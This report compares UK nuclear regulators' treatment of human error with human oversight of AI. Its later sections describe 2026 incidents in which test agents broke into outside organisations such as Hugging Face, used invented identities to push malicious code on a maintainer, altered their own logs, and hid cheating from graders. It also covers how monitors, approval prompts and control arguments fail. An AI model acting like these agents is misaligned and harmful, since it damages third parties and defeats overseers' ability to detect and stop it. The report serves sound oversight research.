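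A project manager with a deadline may be tempted to close an entry in the register just because somebody has replied to it, so ONR wants human factors specialists involved in closing entries. If the company closes an entry without fully resolving it, it should record the remaining shortfall in the safety case, where it may weaken a claim. On large projects, it is also hard to reconcile the separate registers that several designers and suppliers keep.

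### Generic Design Assessment

Since 2007, British regulators have offered Generic Design Assessment (GDA), a review of a reactor design that has no site yet. GDA is voluntary, has three steps and can end in a Design Acceptance Confirmation from ONR, according to World Nuclear News' *Holtec SMR design clears key UK regulatory stage*. A company that wants to build the reactor still needs a site licence.

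*Lessons Learnt from the UK Generic Design Assessment Process*, by Jones, Moscrop and colleagues at ONR, explains the regulator's reasoning. Designers can address its concerns before construction starts, which lowers the financial risk for whoever builds the reactor.

Inspectors sort unresolved matters by urgency. A "GDA Issue" is a significant matter that the designer must resolve before construction of the nuclear part of the plant can begin. An "assessment finding" also matters to safety, but a future licensee can deal with it later.

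### The UK EPR

Two French companies, EDF and AREVA, submitted the UK EPR, a large pressurised water reactor, for Generic Design Assessment (GDA). GDA then had four steps, and inspectors were supposed to examine claims, then arguments, then evidence. They did no human factors assessment in Step 2 and got little further than the claims in Step 3, which left most of the work for Step 4.

In ONR's *Step 4 Human Factors Assessment of the EDF and AREVA UK EPR* (2011), the inspector concluded that the companies had not presented an adequate human factors safety case. They had analysed only four human-based safety claims in support of the UK design, and their list of claims was incomplete, particularly for Type A errors.

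The companies had taken most of their material from Flamanville 3, the EPR under construction in France. They could show parts of a human factors programme, but the inspector called it "piecemeal" and too focused on the main control room. They had relied heavily on operating experience and on design guidance for engineers, with too little formal analysis. Many documents arrived too late for the inspector to assess in full. The inspector accepted that the gap arose partly because French and British regulators approach human factors very differently.

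The control room seemed adequate, as did the general design of workspaces and displays. ONR also accepted, for that stage, the estimate of human error's overall contribution to risk, although it rested mainly on assumptions. But ONR objected that nobody had shown whether operators could do what the safety case required, so the companies could not show that they had reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable.

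ONR raised the gap as GDA Issue GI-UKEPR-HF-01 but did not object to the design proceeding. The EPR developed from reactors with long operating records, and its probabilistic analysis suggested that human error had a limited effect on risk. The inspector also reasoned that designers can usually correct human factors problems without altering major structures or pressure equipment.

ONR's *GDA Close-out for the EDF and AREVA UK EPR™ Reactor* (2013) describes the companies' response. For Type A and Type B errors, they began with the equipment whose failure mattered most to risk. They listed the maintenance, testing and calibration each item would need, using industry data for familiar equipment and expert opinion for new designs. They then worked through the critical tasks with specialists, asking how an error or violation could cause the equipment to fail and what would prevent it.

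The companies did the most extensive work on Type C actions. They analysed the operator actions that contributed most to risk, and the responses to floods inside the plant and to a ruptured steam generator tube. They also explained how the design reduces misdiagnosis, and how a crew would move to the backup controls if the main computer system failed. A rewritten chapter of the pre-construction report brought the claims, arguments and evidence together.

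ONR closed the issue in March 2013, about sixteen months after the critical assessment. The companies had covered every Type C action of high or medium risk, but had fully substantiated only a few and partly substantiated most. The inspector judged that completing the substantiation for a particular site should be straightforward. ONR did not revisit the error probabilities at close-out, having already left them for later.

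A future licensee therefore inherited a register of issues and assumptions along with the design. Staffing, training and operating procedures had been outside the assessment by agreement, although the claims depended on them. The analysis assumed a crew of one operator who decides strategy, another who carries out actions, a supervisor and a safety engineer. It also assumed procedures based on the state of the plant, which the crew can follow without first identifying the fault. A licensee that wanted a different arrangement would have to justify it, even though it had not helped to make the original assumptions.

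### The Rolls-Royce SMR

The Rolls-Royce SMR, a 470-megawatt pressurised water reactor, is a British design with no previous approval abroad. Its human factors work began earlier in the design process. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024), which covers Step 2, reports that the company had identified 430 human-based safety claims (23 of Type A, 74 of Type B and 333 of Type C). The company had not fully substantiated any of them, which ONR accepted because the design was still a concept.

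The company keeps its assumptions in a register called RAIDO, which also covers risks, issues, dependencies and opportunities. ONR approved of the system but did not sample the entries, because the company had only recently introduced it.

The company had no detailed task analysis, so it assigned every human action in its risk model a failure probability of 0.01. ONR asked what would happen if that figure was wrong.

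| Failure probability for every human action | Core damage frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2E-5 |
| 0.1 | 3.6E-6 |
| 0.01 (the company's assumption) | 7.6E-7 |
| 0.001 | 4.7E-7 |

If people were ten times more reliable than assumed, the calculated frequency of core damage would fall by only 38 per cent, because equipment failures account for most of the rest. Even if people always failed, the model would predict core damage about once in 31,000 years. These results suggest that the design tolerates slow or mistaken responses, at least for the faults in the model.

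However, the model covered only reactor faults at power, leaving out shutdown, spent fuel, fires and floods. It also included only Type C errors, which are made in responding to a fault. ONR points out that highly automated reactors are typically more sensitive to maintenance errors than to response errors, so the test omitted the kind of error that may matter most.

The company had also placed 221 operator claims in Class 1, the most important safety class. ONR thought this excessive for such an automated plant, and suspected that many of the actions only kept an important system running, for example by refilling a tank. Over-classification makes the most important actions harder to find, though it does not directly reduce safety.

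A smaller reactor can also leave maintenance technicians less room to work. ONR welcomed the company's use of virtual reality to check access, and noted that inspecting and replacing the bearings that protect the plant from earthquakes could create new work in a confined space. In November 2026 the construction company Skanska finished a demonstrator of the pedestal for these bearings (World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026)). Analysts could use such a model to test access before construction fixes the space around the bearings.

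Step 3, the final step, was due to end in December 2026 under ONR's published timetable. ONR planned to use this step to examine the task analyses, error probabilities and register entries that it could not judge in 2024.

### Other designs in 2026

American companies have submitted several small reactor designs for assessment in Britain. One of these, GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300, completed Step 2 of the regulator's design assessment in December 2025. In ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300* (2025), the inspector found a competent human factors team, methods broadly in line with international practice and a thorough review of operating experience. The designer claims that the plant needs no human action for 72 hours after a design basis accident, but still has to validate this.

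The weaknesses resemble some of those in the EPR case. The risk model did not adequately represent Type A errors, Type B errors or errors of commission. The company had done task analysis but not submitted it, so ONR had no formal support for the error probabilities. The company has no plans for Step 3 and expects any further assessment to involve a future licensee at a particular site. That licensee would have to produce or obtain the missing evidence.

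Holtec's SMR-300 has also completed Step 2. In September 2026 the government directed regulators to begin assessing X-energy's gas-cooled Xe-100 (World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026)). That month the regulators also told ministers how they would speed up licensing (World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026)). Designers could help by submitting their task analysis early, since much of the delay over the EPR's human factors arose because the evidence did not yet exist.

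### Inherited designs

A reactor design from abroad comes with a division of work between people and equipment that another country's regulator has accepted. The designer may have good reasons for this division but may not have documented them in a way that answers the British regulator's questions. The designer is also reluctant to change the division when that would mean departing from a plant that already exists.

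The list of faults can also be too short. Jones and colleagues report that imported safety cases often omit faults during shutdown, in fuel handling and in supporting systems such as ventilation and electrical power. An analyst who derives operator actions from such a list will miss the actions that the omitted faults require. When the designer adds these faults, or equipment to deal with them, the human factors team has to revise its analysis.

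Procedures and training are missing because the company that will write and deliver them may not exist yet. Even a British design such as the Rolls-Royce SMR has this problem.

### Early guesses and late discoveries

Designers can reasonably object that early analysis consists largely of guesses. An analyst cannot time a crew's response before the crew has been hired and the procedure written. If the design changes, the company has to pay for the analysis again. Precise error probabilities may also give managers more confidence than the evidence supports.

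ONR's own reasoning about the EPR gives this objection some support. If designers can usually fix human factors problems without moving walls or pipes, waiting may do little harm. That is plausible for displays, alarms and procedures, but less so for the volume of a tank or the space around a valve, especially in a compact reactor.

Delay can also change what the law requires. Suppose moving a valve to where technicians can reach it would cost £5,000 at the drawing stage and £2 million once the building is finished. The reduction in risk is the same, but the licensee might now argue under ALARP that the cost is grossly disproportionate to it. Finding a problem late can therefore leave the plant permanently less safe.

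Early analysis is much better at showing that a task is impossible than at showing that people will do it reliably. If a technician needs 60 centimetres of space and the drawing allows 40, no later procedure or training will help. A designer can act on that finding without knowing whether the error probability is 0.01 or 0.001. A rough estimate of reliability is enough if the decision stays the same across a wide range of values, as in the Rolls-Royce calculation. If the decision depends on the value, the designer should choose the option that is easier to change later and treat the assumed value as provisional until a real crew can test it.

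## How well people catch the failures of AI systems

Researchers can test human oversight of AI much as licensees test control room crews, by planting a failure and recording who catches it. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and correct or stop it. It covers four tasks: approving actions beforehand, watching the system work, reviewing what it did, and taking over from it. Most experiments with planted failures test approval. Evidence on the other three tasks comes largely from real incidents and clinical records, which show how long some failures lasted but not how many people missed them.

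### Approving an action beforehand

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, originally set its agent, Claude Code, to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

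Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if that many commands were safe. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. (Nothing dangerous ran when they approved.)

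Testers also got worse with repetition. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A developer may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, so the lower figure could be closer to ordinary use.

The study may understate how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the experiment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change, replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode. But the sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the result, and even if people guarding their own work caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

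People seem to read some requests more carefully than others. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they look at plans before answering. This figure is not a detection rate, because users may reject a safe plan that isn't what they wanted.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. More experienced users do so more often. New users let the agent approve everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to an Anthropic usage study described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News puts the figure at over 40 per cent for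 people who have used the agent about 750 times.

Human approval can also catch an AI system's failures. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and access to the open internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only inside an isolated environment built for such files.

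The maintainer, who had one proposed change from a stranger to consider in a familiar project, was in a very different position from a developer on the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. A success rate also can't be estimated from one refusal, and AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### When the advice is wrong

A doctor who accepts or rejects an AI system's diagnosis is also reviewing an output before it takes effect. Medical researchers have run randomised experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence.

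*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

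| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points for the reasoning score. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

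*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

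| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so those cases alone would not have shown how much the groups differed when the suggestions were wrong. Even the very experienced readers got most of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. However, a system that errs 30 per cent of the time is unusually bad, and readers in a real clinic might learn to distrust it.

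The medical education review reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. These findings are a problem for oversight of AI that works at or beyond its supervisor's level, because the supervisor is then less expert and less able to verify the answer.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access to the model must have ignored, or never asked for, much that would have helped them.

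Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring. In the randomised trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers reading doctors' notes could tell which consultations had involved the chatbot hardly better than by guessing. They also found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment, so the doctors do not seem to have copied the chatbot's content. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake, because it did not single out cases where the chatbot was wrong.

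### Watching in real time

Someone watching an agent work has to notice a problem without being alerted to it, then interrupt. Blockchain News reports that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Experienced users also approve more actions automatically, so they may be replacing approval with watching. But an interruption might prevent a disaster or merely reflect a change of mind, and the study did not plant failures for users to catch. The published figures therefore don't include a detection rate for people watching a coding agent that could be compared with the 13.6 per cent for people approving its commands.

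In 2026, AI agents in three sets of cybersecurity tests acted against real organisations outside the tests. The table shows how long it took anyone to notice.

| Tests run by | When the agents acted | How the activity came to light | Time from first known activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 to 13 July, against Hugging Face | The victim's own automated monitoring, then an OpenAI investigation of another alert | A week at most for the victim, 11 days for OpenAI |
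| AISI | 25 to 28 July | General network monitoring | Up to 3 days |
| Anthropic | From April | A search of old records on 23 and 24 July | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had the most chances to notice the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. On-call staff traced the activity and decided not to stop the test. About a month earlier, an internal team had already seen an agent use the message board and other agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI accepted in hindsight that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

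The failure in June was therefore one of judgement, because the tool worked and people looked at what it had found but did not think it serious enough. Anyone counting alerts raised or answered would have recorded this as a success.

In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, runs from 9 to 13 July and covers about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security data. The agents had moved through several of the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes any day of the week, presumably because the weekend had slowed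 its response.

OpenAI did not know at first that the intruders were its own agents. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, 23 days after the June alert, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies then compared what they knew.

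AISI noticed sooner, but still up to three days after the behaviour started. The monitoring that protects its systems in general flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes. Nobody had set up a monitor to watch the test as it ran. AISI thinks such a monitor could have flagged or blocked the behaviour earlier, and is now introducing one.

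All three organisations eventually learned of their incidents, so these times exclude incidents that remain undiscovered. The times also come from tests in which developers had switched off or left out some of the safeguards they use in public products.

### Reviewing afterwards

A reviewer has more time than someone watching live, but far more material. Anthropic began reviewing its old test records two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed.

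Anthropic began searching on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. Almost all of the delay came before anyone decided to look. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents either.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the records at random would have had roughly a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 15,400 for an even chance. Spot checks by people are therefore very unlikely to find failures this rare unless something narrows the search first. In this case, Anthropic knew what to look for because OpenAI had just described it.

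AISI used automated scanning and expert reading to review a much smaller set of 122 runs, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. With so few runs and such a high proportion containing unsanctioned actions, a person reading at random would probably have found one of the 10 fairly soon.

A review also depends on an accurate record. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the observed attempts changed the logs that its graders and monitors finally received, and OpenAI saw little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. The models also described these plans very openly in their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before acting,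 which made the attempts easier to find.

OpenAI searched the reasoning from millions of past attempts and found forms of cheating that had increased during training without its noticing. An advantage of reviewing afterwards is that people can return to the same record with a better question. But the review came too late to prevent the damage to Hugging Face.

Neither company has published results from a test that plants known failures in a set of records and counts how many its reviewers find. Without such results, a search that finds three incidents could have found all of them or only half.

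### Taking over control

Taking over from an AI system may mean stopping it or doing its work. The best example of stopping comes from AISI, where staff ended every test run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

OpenAI needed longer because its agents had spread, and even people with the authority to stop a system may need days to find all of it. OpenAI halted the active tests soon after it began investigating the alert of 19 July. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used to exchange messages. By 23 July, staff reported that all work involving that family of models had stopped, but they later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

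Doing the system's work themselves is a separate problem for people, since Bainbridge's argument implies that they lose skills they no longer practise. The best-known recent test of this was in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

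The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unassisted examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unassisted examinations afterwards. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods, that it is unclear how the researchers selected them, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Busier doctors might have found less anyway. A later review, *Bridging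 the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

If the effect is real, a change of habit seems a more plausible cause than doctors with decades of experience forgetting in three months what an adenoma looks like. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was highlighting growths for them, and they might keep looking this way after the AI is turned off. Habits should be easier to restore than lost knowledge, but someone has to notice that they have changed.

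A loss of unassisted skill would not make the AI harmful overall either. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients, compared with 36.7 per cent for doctors working without it. The loss of skill would matter when the AI fails or is unavailable.

Doctors in the Polish study knew before each examination whether they would have AI, so the study does not measure how they would cope if the system failed halfway through. The incident reports do not measure how long a person needs to understand and finish an agent's half-done work. A person who has to take over suddenly faces both difficulties, in addition to any loss of skill.

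### What improves detection

There is little evidence for training, the most obvious remedy. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training did not remove automation bias, but because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the training reduced it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* sums up earlier trials and suggests that doctors may gain more from a language model when they also receive training in AI, or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow. That evidence concerns using good advice, which is a different skill from rejecting bad advice.

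The medical education review found that explaining an AI system's decision does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of research at Columbia University, gives part of the reason. Doctors tended to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own.

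Both groups also deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view, and explanations that came first had a particularly strong effect on doctors. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a simple change, but it takes time and would be impractical for hundreds of commands a day.

Because more prompts make people worse at catching failures, fewer prompts may help. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones, so users see far fewer prompts. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about one session in ten has included a block. A developer who sees a question that rarely might read it, but Anthropic's study did not test people under those conditions.

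The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89 per cent, which was much better than people did, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

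Automated review improves when people test it with attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier being tested, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. OpenAI's automated reviewer was not running during the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

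People can use AI for the later stages as well. Hugging Face used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it had to switch to a model it could run itself.

A rough check using Anthropic's experiment suggests that adding a person to a classifier catches few extra dangerous commands. The classifier let 116 through, and the testers refused only six of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

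## Applying the nuclear limits to AI safety arguments

AI developers use safety cases to argue that their systems are safe, and risk reports to explain why they consider a model's remaining risk acceptable. Both rely on people to catch failures, even though people miss most planted failures in some experiments. A nuclear inspector would first ask whether the conclusion still holds if nobody catches the failure.

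### How AI safety arguments credit people

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

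DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to cause harm. Without that oversight, a less skilled system could also cause harm, so the safety case credits the overseers.

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the published argument. They found no account in it of what its reviewers do, who can approve an action, how quickly anyone would intervene, or how staff would shut the system down. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research. If it was research, judging it by a nuclear standard would be harsh.

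Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes more specifically what people do. Automated monitors select records of the model's work inside the company, and researchers read roughly 50 of these records a week. Staff also review code before it enters shared codebases. Anthropic rates the overall risk as very low, though higher than for its earlier models, and acknowledges that monitoring after the fact is unsuitable for irreversible actions.

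METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring. This conclusion gives the developers more credit for ending a rogue deployment than for preventing one.

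The EU AI Act will soon require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*). The Act does not specify how those people stay competent when AI does the routine work.

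The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, listed Article 14 among the provisions that the amendment proposed to delay.

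### Earlier comparisons with nuclear power

Nobody appears to have published a test of AI oversight against ONR's limits on crediting operators. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She sorted them into four groups, covering the early governance of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ, because it is worth knowing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

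Engineers have combined parts of the two subjects. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) proposes analysing AI failure and human error together in industrial plants. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators' joint principles for AI in nuclear applications, which cover how people intervene. Gan and Gan come closest to the comparison with operator credit, applying rules on practice and testing from reactor operation to people who check AI systems' work.

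### Seven premises

The claim that people will catch a failure before it does harm depends on at least seven premises. The table pairs each with a nuclear counterpart. ONR wrote its guidance for nuclear facilities, so these pairings are inferences, as are the judgements below about what a developer should have to show.

| Premise | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|
| A signal of the failure reaches a person | Principle ESS.13, on showing operators whether a safety system is needed and has worked |
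| Enough time remains | The thirty-minute rule and its timeline |
| The information supports diagnosis | The condition on adequate information in paragraph 633 |
| A competent person is present and free to act | Principles EHF.8, EHF.11 and EHF.12, on competence, staffing and fitness |
| The corrective action works, and the AI system cannot negate it | Paragraph 404, which bars operators from negating a correct safety action |
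| Successive checks fail independently | Analysis of dependence, with a floor under very low results |
| Trials support the claimed reliability | Integrated system validation |

The claim fails if any of its seven premises fails. If each premise had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all seven hold would be only 48 per cent.

### Signals, time and diagnosis

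A monitor can detect a failure without anyone finding out. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. Anthropic's monitors flagged both incidents, but a later filter that focuses on the most serious risks did not pass them to a researcher. A safety case should count a signal only when it reaches someone who can act, as ONR's timeline does.

Sometimes reviewers get no signal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped the filters from blocking conversations and from recording what they had flagged. About 50,000 people had access under this setting. Reviewers could have found the flagged conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts, so a safety case could not credit them with a prompt response.

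People can run out of time to intervene even when a failure is obvious. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Barrett and colleagues use the case to dispute DeepMind's assumption that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. If the losses grew steadily, the firm had lost about $300 million after 30 minutes. When harm accumulates like this, there is no single moment after which intervention becomes useless, so a developer would have to state how much harm it accepts before a person intervenes.

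The principle behind ONR's thirty-minute figure seems to transfer to AI, but there is no reason to copy the figure itself, which ONR uses to size reactor equipment. A developer could assume that people do nothing useful for a fixed period after an alert, and show that automatic protection is sufficient during that period. It could set the period from drills that measure how long staff take to stop every copy of an agent. In the 2026 incidents, AISI stopped every copy less than an hour after the alert, but OpenAI needed several days.

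Some experimental evidence counts against the premise about diagnosis. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular fault. Their mistake resembles inferring that coolant is flowing because the pump has power. A program that passes its standard tests may still do the wrong thing, so a reviewer needs some way to see what it does.

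### People who can act

American regulators assume that a reactor operator's competence can lapse. As Gan and Gan explain, a licensed operator has to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and all operators take an annual operating test. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI systems. Checkers would do a minimum amount of work without their usual automated tool and take regular tests without it, and anyone who fell below the minimum would return under supervision.

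They support this with a mathematical model of an organisation that relies on both staff and an automated checker. In the model, the better the checker is, the less the organisation gains from having its staff keep up their skills.

| Automated checker | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| More informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

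These figures are assumed, not observed, but they show how a safety case could be right about normal operation and badly wrong about the fallback. A promise to retrain staff does not solve the problem. If staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each month and new training takes four months to take effect, they need to start with 37 per cent more skill than the minimum.

Competent people also need authority. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. A reviewer who has to ask a busy manager before stopping an agent is in that position, and the timeline should include the manager's response time.

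In a reactor, paragraph 404 protects a correct machine from a mistaken operator. With an AI agent, the person's actions need protection, because the agent might undo them. Anthropic does not give Mythos Preview permission to manage access controls, which should make it harder for the model to restore access that someone has removed. But Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems may help write the monitors and logs later used to oversee them. A developer that credits a stop command should show that the command works on a running agent and does not depend on software the agent can change.

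### Independent checks and realistic trials

Developers often respond to doubts about one check by adding another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that having many checks provides little assurance if they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption. For example, two reviewers who read the same AI-written summary of a request will both miss whatever the summary leaves out.

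*The Competence Shadow* (2026) models this effect for engineers who use AI to help identify hazards. It assumes, among other things, that they spend about 70 per cent of their effort verifying what the AI found, leaving little for finding hazards it missed. Under these assumptions, performance is 20 per cent worse than without AI. The result depends on the chosen values, but it gives a reason to have at least one reviewer form a view before seeing the AI's.

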